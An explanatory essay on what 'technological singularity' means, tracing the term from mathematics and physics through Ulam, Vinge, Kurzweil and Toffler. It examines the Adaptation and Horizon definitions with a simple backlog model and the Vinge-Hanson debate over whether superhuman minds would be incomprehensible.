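# What "technological singularity" means: the competing definitions and what each predicts

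## Where the word came from and what it was borrowed to say

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point in technology after which human life would no longer follow familiar patterns. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Since 2025, the heads of several artificial-intelligence companies have applied the word to the present or the very near future, without agreeing on what it means. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described it as the point where artificial intelligence "advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension", and added that it has "no agreed measurable threshold and no set date". That description combines rapid progress with a loss of control and understanding, but these need not occur together. For example, a technology might advance very fast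 while people still understand it.

Authors who try to be more exact mostly end up with one of five definitions:

- On the Adaptation definition, the singularity is when change comes faster than people or institutions can adjust to it.
- On the Horizon definition, it is a point beyond which nobody standing before it can predict or understand the future.
- On the Irrelevance definition, it is the point where technological progress and human affairs cease to bear on each other.
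- On the Superintelligence definition, it is the creation of minds greater than human, with the consequences that follow.
- On the Finite-time definition, it is a date at which some measure of progress would become infinite.

Part of the disagreement goes back to the word itself, which already had more than one meaning when writers on technology took it over.

### The word in mathematics and physics

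In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

A singularity doesn't have to involve infinity, though. The absolute value of x, which is x with any minus sign dropped, is finite for every x, but its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1. The graph has no slope at the corner, so mathematicians count that as a singularity too. Fast growth doesn't guarantee a singularity either. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, gives a finite total at every date. Reaching infinity at a definite date takes faster growth, such as hyperbolic growth, whose percentage rate rises with size.

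Physicists use the word for a breakdown in spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a typical black hole, a region from which not even light escapes, has a singularity at its centre. Gravity may grow stronger without bound on the way in, and a traveller's path ends after a finite time with no possible continuation. The word has no exact meaning in physics to borrow, because physicists disagree widely about how to define a singularity, and even the leading definition is known only as "semiofficial". A singularity can't straightforwardly be treated as a thing in a place, since a location requires the well-behaved geometry that has failed. Many physicists think the infinities show general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, failing as a description, while others expect real and very strange phenomena there. Any graph of technological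 progress that rises to infinity is open to the same doubt, because it may describe the future or somebody may have extended the curve too far.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and no signal from inside it can reach an observer outside. It limits what that observer can learn, whereas a singularity is where the structure of spacetime itself breaks down. Nothing has to break down at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole could cross it without noticing. Physicists also study the hypothetical case of a "naked" singularity, which has no horizon and which outsiders could therefore see. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On a strict reading of the image, he meant that there is no way back but that the breakdown itself is still to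 come.

### Infinity, breakdown and a blocked view

Applied to history, the word can therefore mean that something becomes infinite, that a rule stops holding, or that nobody can see past a certain point. *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995) is an interview with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularise the term. Kelly used the first meaning, explaining a singularity as "the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite", and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge used the third meaning in his answer and did not mention infinity. He said that if people make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and that the word applies because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

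Ten years later, Vinge (2005) explained in the slides for a talk what he had borrowed from mathematics and physics. He took the mathematical sense of "a place where some regularity property is lost", and noted that nothing there need become infinite. He also took the physical sense of a place where the rules profoundly change and what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

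The two ideas Vinge kept, that the rules change and that nobody can foresee what follows, are also separable. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the rule changed overnight, but everyone knew the new rule in advance. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead, even though the laws of physics stay the same. Vinge combined the two ideas from the start. In a January 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he compared the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called it just as impenetrable. Physicists locate the breakdown of known laws at the centre of a black hole, but outsiders cannot see in because of its horizon.

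### One sentence of Ulam's

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological history predates Vinge's and appears in a tribute to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the long tribute, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam briefly recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these made human history seem to be approaching "some essential singularity", a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

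The word "singularity" may have been Ulam's rather than von Neumann's. Ulam puts a remark of von Neumann's in quotation marks just before this sentence, but uses none here. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is more than Ulam's text supports. Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged letters about a draft of the article, which Ulam had sent on 30 December 1957 with a warning that he had written it "in haste". That draft already contains the sentence, word for word. The sentence deserves a close reading because so many people have built on it, but it paraphrases an undated conversation and is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed.

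The "ever accelerating progress" Ulam describes is not enough to produce a singularity, since exponential growth accelerates forever without reaching one. The missing element could be a steeper law of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, or a fixed limit that the rising speed eventually exceeds, such as people's capacity to adjust. Ulam specifies neither. He does couple technology with "the mode of human life", so the acceleration includes changes in how people live as well as in how their machines perform.

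"Essential singularity" may be ordinary English for a fundamental break, but it is also a technical term that two mathematicians would have known. The function 1/x has a simpler kind of singularity at zero: its size grows without limit as x approaches zero from either side. The function e^(1/x), where e is the constant 2.718…, behaves differently on each side. At x = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at x = −0.1 it is about 0.000045; closer to zero, it grows without limit on the right and approaches zero on the left. If x can be a complex number, it can approach zero from every direction in a plane, and the function takes every value except zero infinitely often in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. A point like this, where the function has no limit, not even an infinite one, is called an essential singularity. Somebody who used the term strictly would therefore have been thinking more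 of lost regularity than of infinite progress.

There is a little evidence for the strict reading. On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of future events by "a sort of analytic continuation". This is also a term from complex analysis. It means extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and no such extension can pass through an essential singularity. It is unclear whether Ulam meant to connect the two phrases.

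In "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", the words "as we know them" allow that affairs of some other kind might go on, so Ulam is not reporting a prophecy of extinction. In the remark he quotes just before, von Neumann worries that "the interests of humanity may change" and that people may lose their curiosity about science. This is milder than what most later writers have found in the passage, and it may be close to what the two men were discussing.

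Ulam gives no cause and no date. The nearest thing to von Neumann's own view is a magazine essay, *Can We Survive Technology* (von Neumann, 1955). He argued there that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so people had so far used faster technology to run larger operations in the same time, rather than the same operations in less time. The size of the earth limits this expansion. In a later passage, which *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, he attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and held that the world could no longer absorb further acceleration by extending the area of operations. He wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end. If he had the same idea in mind during the conversation, then the cause was fast technology on a small planet, with nuclear weapons as the leading case, and it involved no superhuman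 mind. But the link to the conversation is a conjecture, and in the essay he wrote of a "crisis" rather than a "singularity".

Ulam's sentence is open enough that later authors could find nearly any definition in it. Those who start from the acceleration get the Adaptation definition, or the Finite-time definition if they also take "singularity" to mean infinity. Those who read "beyond which" as a limit on what we can foresee get the Horizon definition, and those who stress that human affairs "could not continue" come close to the Irrelevance definition. The Superintelligence definition adds a cause, which Ulam's sentence doesn't name. Vinge noticed this and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. Yet in a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, Vinge said von Neumann's point was that the situation would become "unknowable",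 although Ulam reports nothing about what anyone could know.

Vinge's own idea also changed when others repeated it. In 1989, only six years after his column, a story by Marc Stiegler credited him with the notion of a time when "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The story replaced greater-than-human intelligence with the speed of change.

### A short chronology

- 1958: Ulam publishes his sentence about an "essential singularity".
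- 1965: The British statistician I. J. Good argues that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and calls the result an "intelligence explosion".
- 1983: Vinge, who by his own account first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, makes what Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".
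- 1993: At a NASA symposium, Vinge predicts greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and says he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.
- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, about a period of extremely rapid change; Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, gives his dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for a merger of humans and computers.
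- 2025 and 2026: Altman announces that the event horizon is behind us; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees the singularity's early form in May 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026); in July Altman and Elon Musk both say that we are in it; and in December Altman says that we are "on the eve" of it.

### Four questions for any definition

To decide whether some event was the singularity, or would be, one needs a definition that answers four questions.

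1. What causes it? Ulam leaves this blank. Von Neumann's essay would suggest the general pace of technology, while Vinge insists on minds greater than human and allows several routes to them, including computers, networks and improved human brains. A future with very fast progress and no such minds is a singularity on one answer and not on the other.

2. What quantity or condition changes? If something is to become infinite, it has to be something with a number attached, such as population, economic output or computing speed. "Progress" has no unit. A blocked view needs no number, but it does need a test, for instance whether forecasts that people made beforehand still hold afterwards.

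3. For whom? An event horizon hides things only from observers outside it. Vinge describes the change "from the human point of view", and his favourite comparison is the rise of humankind among the animals, which overturned the world for the other animals and which humans find fairly easy to follow. Altman raised the same issue in December 2026. As Sanders reports, he wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still understand and predict the future, but he doubts that the limit must last for ever, "because I think people will get smarter". If he is right, what is past understanding for people today may not be so for their successors.

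4. Is it a moment or a period? The function 1/x fails at a single point. For the transition in history, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Altman has sided with gradualness: TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Only something that lasts has an inside for people to be in, as he said they were in July, and only something that hasn't started yet has an eve. With a long transition and no agreed first day, one person can say "in" and another "on the eve" in the same week, and no observation will settle which of them is right.

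## Progress faster than people can adapt

Under the Adaptation definition, a singularity happens when change outruns people's ability to adjust. This is the least exotic of the five definitions because ordinary inventions would be enough if they came quickly enough, without a superhuman machine or any quantity going to infinity. Vinge, however, denied that technical riches nobody could absorb would amount to a singularity. Writers who use the definition tend to give plenty of figures for the speed of change but hardly any for the speed of adjustment, and many of the definition's difficulties stem from this gap.

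### Toffler's limit

The idea is older than its use as a definition of the singularity. In 1965 the American journalist Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer from too much change in too short a time. His 1970 book *Future Shock* argued that the amount of change people can absorb has "discoverable limits". He was building on the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in 1922 that customs and laws change more slowly than tools and that this gap, which he called "cultural lag", causes social trouble. Toffler thought the gap between how fast people's surroundings change and how fast people can respond also mattered. In his view, speed itself does harm, whichever direction the change takes.

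His best evidence came from medical research. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, at the University of Washington, had asked thousands of people to rank life events by how much adjustment each required, and turned the answers into scores. The death of a spouse scored 100, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. In 1967 Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, gave 3,000 men on three cruisers a questionnaire about changes in their lives over the past year, then checked the ships' medical records after about six months at sea. The 10% of men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the least.

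That is respectable evidence that change harms people, but not that there is a limit to how much they can adapt to. The events were mostly bereavements, promotions, mortgages and quarrels with in-laws, and few of them had much to do with technology. Men with unsettled lives may also fall ill for other reasons, such as poverty. Toffler reports that illness grew more likely and more severe as the scores rose, but he doesn't identify a score at which men stopped coping.

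Toffler described an illness of individuals, which he thought many people already had in 1970. He had no particular date in history in mind. The closest he came to describing a turning point was to warn of "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control the rate of change.

### What Kurzweil's sentence requires

Ray Kurzweil's definition can easily be read as a version of the same idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period when technology will change so quickly, and its impact will be "so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil (2006) used almost the same words in *Reinventing humanity*, describing change "so fast and far-reaching" that it permanently alters human existence.

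Neither sentence mentions adapting. The condition is that life changes permanently, and people can adapt to a permanent change. Suppose doctors find a treatment that halts ageing, everyone has it within five years, and pensions, careers and families settle into a new pattern within ten. Human life would be irreversibly transformed, but nobody would have fallen behind. People can also fall behind a change that has little effect on how they live. For example, the software in some trade might change every month, so that nobody masters one version before the next arrives.

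Kurzweil also quotes Ulam's sentence about an "essential singularity", but with an ellipsis in place of "and changes in the mode of human life", the phrase most useful to someone defending the Adaptation definition.

Kurzweil discusses whether humans can keep up, but as a problem for the people who make progress rather than for those who have to live with it. Some critics had argued that the acceleration must stall once it became too fast for humans to follow. Kurzweil agreed that unenhanced humans would reach such a point ("clearly so"), but replied that machines, and people who had merged with machines, would continue the trend. He therefore sees human slowness as an obstacle that progress will overcome, whereas under the Adaptation definition it is what makes the event a singularity. He comes closest to that definition when he says that history will appear to rupture, but he immediately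 adds that it will look this way to "unenhanced biological humanity". Despite the similar wording, the same future could count as a singularity under one definition and not the other.

Some people do define the singularity as progress faster than people can adapt, a definition that Kurzweil's sentence only resembles. In 2016 the blogger Ben Wheatley, in *The Singularity is Dead, Long Live The Singularity*, defined it as the date from which "the average human cannot keep up with the rate of progress", and thought it had already passed. As evidence, he listed some two dozen developments, from printed organs to robots that milk cows, and asked how many people had kept track of them. That tests awareness, but people adjust to plenty of things they have never heard of, as when a family drinks milk without knowing that a robot milked the cow.

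Later in the same post, Wheatley asked a question that fits his definition better: "How fast can you adapt?" He calculated that, at the average British salary, a machine that already knows a job has a £500 advantage over a person who needs a week to learn it, £2,200 over one who needs a month, and £80,000 over one who needs a degree.

### When unfinished adjustments pile up

To make the definition exact, let T_c be the average time between changes that demand an adjustment, T_a the time one adjustment takes, and n the number of adjustments that can proceed at once. New adjustments then arrive at a rate of 1/T_c a year, and people can finish at most n/T_a a year. Unfinished adjustments pile up when arrivals outrun completions, which is when

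T_a / T_c > n.

The left-hand side is the number of adjustments people would need to be making at any one time to keep up.

Suppose an adjustment takes 10 years, people can make two at once, and a new change arrives every 20 years. T_a/T_c is then 0.5, and people have nothing to adjust to half the time. Now suppose the gap between changes halves every 15 years. After 15 years, a change arrives every 10 years and one adjustment is always under way. After 30 years, a change arrives every 5 years and two adjustments are always under way. This is the crossing, because people have no spare capacity left. After 45 years, a change arrives every 2.5 years. Keeping up would take four adjustments at once, but people can manage only two, so the backlog grows by one for every two changes that arrive.

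People may also adjust faster over time. If T_a halves every 30 years, the crossing comes after 60 years, when changes arrive every 1.25 years and each takes 2.5 years to absorb. If T_a halves every 15 years, the ratio stays at 0.5 and the crossing never comes, even though changes would eventually come fast enough to bewilder anyone alive at the start.

For other numbers, write h_c for the time in which T_c halves and h_a for the time in which T_a halves. As long as h_a is longer than h_c, the crossing comes after

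t = log₂(n × T_c / T_a) ÷ (1/h_c − 1/h_a)

years, where T_c and T_a have their starting values (and 1/h_a is zero if adjustment never speeds up). The formula is much more sensitive to some of its inputs than to others. With T_a fixed, doubling n from two to four delays the crossing only from year 30 to year 45. But if T_a halves every 20 years instead of every 30, the crossing moves from year 60 to year 120. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. If T_c therefore halves every 10 years and T_a stays fixed, the crossing in the example comes after 20 years. So the date depends heavily on whether adjustment is speeding up nearly as fast as change, and that is just where evidence is thinnest.

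Acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for change to outpace adaptation. If the time between changes and the time people need to adapt both halve every 15 years, change accelerates forever without crossing the threshold. And if change stopped accelerating just past the threshold, at one change every 4 years, the backlog would still grow by one unfinished adjustment every 20 years. If inventions dried up for a while, people would clear the backlog, so a society could pass the threshold and come back. That is impossible with a transformation that is irreversible by definition.

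The model is crude because it treats every adjustment as the same size and assumes nobody can skip one, though someone who never learned to use a fax machine could go straight to email. It also leaves out the possibility that people who are already behind take longer to adapt to each new change, which seems likely if Toffler was right about stress.

Even so, it improves on the best-known graph of the idea, which has no numbers. As WorkingNation recounts, Astro Teller of Google's research lab X drew the graph for the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who put it in a book. It showed technological change overtaking people's ability to adapt. Gizmodo called the graph "completely meaningless" because it didn't define technology, its rate of change, or human adaptability, and I think that complaint is fair.

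The demand for adjustment and people's capacity to adjust can be compared on a graph only if they share a unit. Adjustments per year would work, with 1/T_c for the demand and n/T_a for the capacity, but someone would have to measure both.

### Whose adjustments?

T_a and n also depend on who is adapting. A worker can learn a new tool in months, while a profession may have to wait for new training courses and for older members to retire. The table uses the same series of changes as before, with one every 20 years at first and the gap halving every 15 years. It holds each group's T_a fixed, and the values of T_a and n are invented.

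| Who must adjust | T_a | n | Falls behind once changes come more often than every | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker learning a new tool | 1 year | 1 | 1 year | year 65 |
| A legislature writing new rules | 5 years | 2 | 2.5 years | year 45 |
| A profession retraining its members | 10 years | 2 | 5 years | year 30 |
| A society changing its habits | 40 years | 4 | 10 years | year 15 |

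In this example the society falls behind fifty years before the worker does. Two people could agree on every fact about the year 40 and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened, because one had workers in mind and the other had professions. In real cases T_c also varies between groups, since surgeons have to adapt to a new surgical robot but a legislature may not have to.

Toffler wrote about millions of ordinary people in the richest countries, and Wheatley about the average human. Wheatley also worried about a machine with an IQ of only 85, which he estimated would make 15.9% of the world permanently unemployable. This would not be a singularity by his definition, because the average human would still be keeping up, even though about one person in six would have no way to catch up.

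In a talk about *Thank You for Being Late*, the book that contains Teller's graph, Friedman (2017) argued that institutions have fallen behind technology. He said that technology took off around 2007, with the iPhone, cloud computing and a collapse in the cost of reading a genome, but that the regulation and political reform that should have followed "completely froze" because of the 2008 crisis. If he is right, T_c fell and T_a rose at about the same time. A society can therefore cross the threshold partly because political reform has stalled, a much less futuristic event than the word "singularity" suggests.

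If the whole species has to adapt, and adapting means evolving, then T_a is very large. Kurzweil notes that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years. Farming, writing and cities all arrived within a small fraction of that time, so on this reading the singularity happened before written history.

### How long adjustment has taken

Few measurements of T_a exist, and the usable ones range from under ten years to several decades. Toffler cites a study by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute of how long new household appliances took to go from first sale to peak production. The average was 34 years for a group introduced in the United States before 1920, including the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and 8 years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959, including television.

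These figures, which Toffler presented as proof that change was speeding up, are equally good evidence that people were adjusting faster, since a product reaches peak production only when households are ready to buy it. The same is true of Kurzweil's observation that a quarter of the population of advanced countries was using the World Wide Web within a decade of its invention. A falling adoption time lowers both T_a and T_c, so it can't show by itself which is falling faster.

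Buying a machine is also quicker than reorganising work around it. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. A factory built for steam had one engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with one big motor saved little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Similarly, large companies began buying computers in the 1950s, but in the late 1980s economists were still puzzled by how little effect on productivity they could find.

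Habits and values may take even longer to change. Erasmatazz's *Necessity of Adaptation*, an essay on a personal website, estimates that Americans took two generations or more to change their behaviour enough to reduce deaths from car accidents, although the danger was obvious all along. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, reviewed Toffler's book in *Future Shock revisited* (2014). He estimated that "postmodern" values had spread from 2–3% of people in affluent countries in 1970 to perhaps 25–30%, and described change in values as fairly stable and gradual. Both estimates are informed guesses, but they suggest that such changes take decades.

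Some firms have tried to shorten it. Friedman describes how the chief executive of the telephone company AT&T, which then had 360,000 employees, began every year with a speech on where the business was going and which skills staff would need that year. An employee there faces a T_c of about a year and has to learn on the job, because a three-year degree would be out of date by graduation.

When T_a is long and T_c is short, much depends on n. According to the book-summary service Shortform, Friedman held that by 2016 the world became noticeably different every five to seven years. If each of those changes took as long to absorb as factory electricity did, roughly 40 years, a society would have to make six to eight adjustments at once. That may be possible, since different people make the adjustments in hospitals, schools and factories. None of these authors has measured n for a society, so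 we can't tell from these figures whether the crossing has happened.

### A line that people keep crossing

People have announced many times that progress has become too fast for them to adapt. Toffler wrote in 1970 that future shock was already a real sickness. Wheatley thought in 2016 that the date had passed. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, described future shock as having now arrived, 47 years after Toffler's book. Gizmodo traces the underlying argument back to the Industrial Revolution. If every generation reaches this point, then reaching it is an ordinary part of modern life and a poor candidate for a turning point in history.

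One reply is that the earlier announcements were false alarms. Toffler quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that the world had changed as much since his birth as it had between Julius Caesar's time and his birth. Boulding lived through that change and had a distinguished career. Hines thinks people have proved more adaptable and resilient than Toffler forecast, citing the general principle that "systems seek equilibrium", though he grants that there is a compelling case on either side. The critic Ted Gioia goes further in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, arguing that the exact opposite of Toffler's prediction came true. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the fact that rich societies did not break down.

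Another reply is that some of the crossings were real, but local and temporary. In the early nineteenth century, English handloom weavers lost their living to power looms faster than most of them could find another, though the rest of the country eventually adjusted. To keep such cases from counting as singularities, a defender of the definition can require that most people fall behind and that the backlog never clear. This preserves the idea of a single turning point, but people living through a backlog can't be sure that it will never clear. For the same reason, signs that people are failing to keep up today can't establish that a singularity has begun.

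Another objection is that keeping up is a matter of degree. Toffler's sailors became more prone to illness as their scores rose, and adjusting to the car has no clear end point. The model partly answers this, because a growing backlog differs in kind from a stable one. The vagueness then affects the date more than the concept. Somebody still has to decide which changes count and when an adjustment is complete, and reasonable choices could move that date by decades.

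### Adjusting faster, and merging with the machines

The most serious objection is that technology speeds up adjustment too. Scientists noticed that new chemicals were thinning the ozone layer and forecast the effects before the damage became widespread, which no earlier society could have done. News of a problem now crosses the world in seconds. If T_a falls as quickly as T_c, the two never cross, however fast change becomes.

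Whether T_a can keep falling depends on its slowest part. Software can shorten a training course, but children still take years to grow up, elections come at fixed intervals, and trust between strangers takes time to build. In the earlier case with no crossing, T_a starts at 10 years and halves every 15. If no technology can shorten 2 of those 10 years, only the other 8 halve. After 60 years they have shrunk to half a year, which makes T_a 2.5 years, while changes arrive every 1.25 years. The ratio has reached 2, and people fall behind. Any fixed minimum has this effect if change keeps accelerating, though a smaller minimum delays it. The argument therefore depends on whether some necessary part of adjusting has a minimum length.

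Kurzweil in effect replies that progress won't outpace people's ability to adapt, because people will change too. He expects humans to merge with their technology and think at its speed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying this will multiply human intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, while Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives a millionfold by the same year. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who each think a thousand times faster than people do now. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, so a change every year would seem slow.

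If Kurzweil is right, his definition and the Adaptation definition disagree completely. The merger is central to what he calls the Singularity, but it would also let people keep pace, so those who merged would never reach the adaptation threshold. Only those who declined to merge would fall behind. Kurzweil represents them in an imagined dialogue through Molly, a woman of 2004 who says she already has trouble keeping up. A machine-era character from 2048 offers to be her assistant and tells her that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, meaning if she accepts enhancement. With only the assistant's help, she might cope well enough in practice, but the assistant would be doing the adapting for her.

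The reply has weak points even if the technology works. Faster thinking shortens the thinking part of an adjustment, but does less for the parts that involve building things or waiting for results. The machines that produce the changes would also speed up, so merged people would keep up only if their adjusting accelerated as much as the inventing. Kurzweil also says that biological intelligence is effectively fixed and that the nonbiological part will come to predominate, so one could doubt whether people are the ones keeping up. He answers that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", but anyone who rejects that description will say that humans fell behind and something else took over. Merging would itself be a very large adjustment with its own T_a, and it could prevent the crossing only for people who completed it in time.

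## Progress that cannot be foreseen or understood

The Horizon definition places the singularity at the point where people can no longer foresee or understand progress. The Adaptation definition concerns how well people cope with progress, so either definition can be met without the other. If software companies published their plans ten years ahead and kept to them, but released products so fast that nobody learned one before the next arrived, only the Adaptation definition would be met, because people would have foreseen the changes they couldn't keep up with. Only the Horizon definition would be met if a single discovery overturned every forecast and nothing else important happened for fifty years, since people would have plenty of time to adjust.

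### Vinge's wall

The definition goes back to the essay Vinge presented at the NASA symposium in 1993, which called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, since they try to work out in detail what technology may lead to. They could once place their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now they "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

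Vinge's argument that progress will become unforeseeable rests on a view about what drives it. He pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A forecast based on the pace of natural selection would have been badly wrong about the last ten thousand years. Vinge expected an equally large change once greater-than-human minds did the inventing. Nearly all models of progress assume human inventors, so they would then fail.

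Faster thinking alone would not make the future opaque. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that merely runs faster, and he asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a deeper difference, although he found it hard to say what. He also wrote that thinking about strong superhumanity gives "our best guesses" about the world after the singularity. It is odd to offer guesses about a world behind an opaque wall, and his critics later emphasized this.

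### Unforeseeable, incomprehensible or less knowable

"Unknowable" can stand for at least three claims about the future, which people often run together:

- It is unforeseeable, so nobody can say beforehand what will happen.
- It is incomprehensible, so people today could not understand it even if somebody described it to them.
- It is less knowable than the past was, so people can foresee and understand some of it, but less than earlier generations could of the advances ahead of them.

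People can understand an event they couldn't predict, such as a roulette ball landing in a particular pocket. They can also predict events they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years, probably without knowing that the earth's shadow causes them. So an argument that people couldn't understand superhuman minds does not show that they couldn't predict anything about them. Nor does an argument that such minds would be unpredictable show that people couldn't understand them.

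"Unforeseeable" is ambiguous. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post of July 1998, distinguishes between failing to predict which possibility will come about and failing to imagine the possibilities at all. People in 1798 could not have predicted what 1898 would be like, but Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, had already thought of preserving people to revive them later. According to the post, Vinge worried about a failure of imagination. Science-fiction writers can do their work without predicting the future correctly, but they have to be able to imagine one.

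The claims also need different evidence. One can check whether something was unforeseeable by looking up the forecasts people made before it happened. To learn whether it is incomprehensible, someone has to try to explain it, and a failure may only mean that the explanation was bad.

### Two points in place of a wall

Vinge defended his view at length in a 1998 debate. The economist Robin Hanson arranged it because conversations about the singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered each of them, and an open e-mail discussion followed from 6 to 20 September.

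In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He argued that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress this intelligence brought about would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He added in a message to the list that this leaves entirely open what the world would look like afterwards, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

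"Qualitatively less understandable" is a much weaker description than a wall that blocks our view of the future. "Less understandable" doesn't pick out a point in history unless someone says how much less. "Qualitatively" is supposed to mark the break, but Vinge gave no test for it. Most people find quantum mechanics less understandable than the steam engine, and many physicists would call the difference one of kind, so one could argue that progress became qualitatively less understandable in the 1920s. Vinge can exclude this case because no superhuman mind discovered quantum mechanics, but he would then be defining the singularity by its cause, and the blocked view would be only one of its effects.

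### Goldfish

Vinge's argument for the stronger claim, that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, is an analogy. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Superhuman minds would stand to human minds roughly as human minds stand to those of goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot understand people, and no amount of time or explanation would help them.
3. Therefore people could not understand superhuman minds, or the progress those minds made.

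Hanson accepted that goldfish are clueless about people but denied that humans would be similarly clueless about superhumans. The comparison works only if minds form a single scale on which no creature can understand another that is much higher up. In Hanson's view, goldfish can't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans have general language, and theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems that can't. Humans and superhumans would be on the same side of that line, with goldfish on the other. Hanson added that even very stupid computer programs can handle almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail.

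Hanson also thought that the limits of one person's understanding do not limit humanity's. Groups of people already run systems that none of their members could understand alone. He thought our view of the future fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than stopping at a wall, as Vinge thought.

This reply is weakest where it moves from "can express" to "can understand". Someone with a pencil could carry out every calculation a chess program makes. At one operation a second, a billion operations would take about 32 years, while a modern computer does them in about a second. The person would end up with the program's move but might have no idea why it was good. General abilities therefore guarantee that a person can follow each step, given time, but not that anyone can hold the whole in mind. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, took Hanson's side but granted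 that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold. He likened this to the gap between two computers with different amounts of memory, which he thought much less profound than the gap between a computer and a wristwatch. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much memory the ideas need. If an idea takes a thousand human lifetimes to go through, being able to understand it in principle is of little use to people.

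In reply to Hanson, Vinge said that he had no "killer argument" and offered only some reasons for his intuition, most of which rest on guesses about what superhuman minds would be like. He still supported the strong claim on intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In one version of that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with an enormous amount of unconscious work going on below it. From outside, such a creature would look rather like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge continued to assert without hesitation the "mild form" of his claim, that technology in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable.

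The goldfish comparison may also be right in another sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that one could know a great deal about a future world and still have no idea what it would be like to live in it. If somebody filled the universe with the greatest possible pleasure, people today could state that fact but could not imagine the feeling. Vinge gave his own example in a 1996 essay about a worldwide system of billions of reasoning machines that merge into larger minds and split up again as the work requires. A reader can easily follow the description but will find it much harder to grasp what it would be like to live as one of those minds, without a lasting self. Bostrom thought that people could still make many useful predictions about a future that was incomprehensible in this way.

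### Forecasting a stronger player

An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A club chess player facing a grandmaster, for example, can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will play. Anyone who could predict the grandmaster's move in every position could play those moves and would be just as strong.

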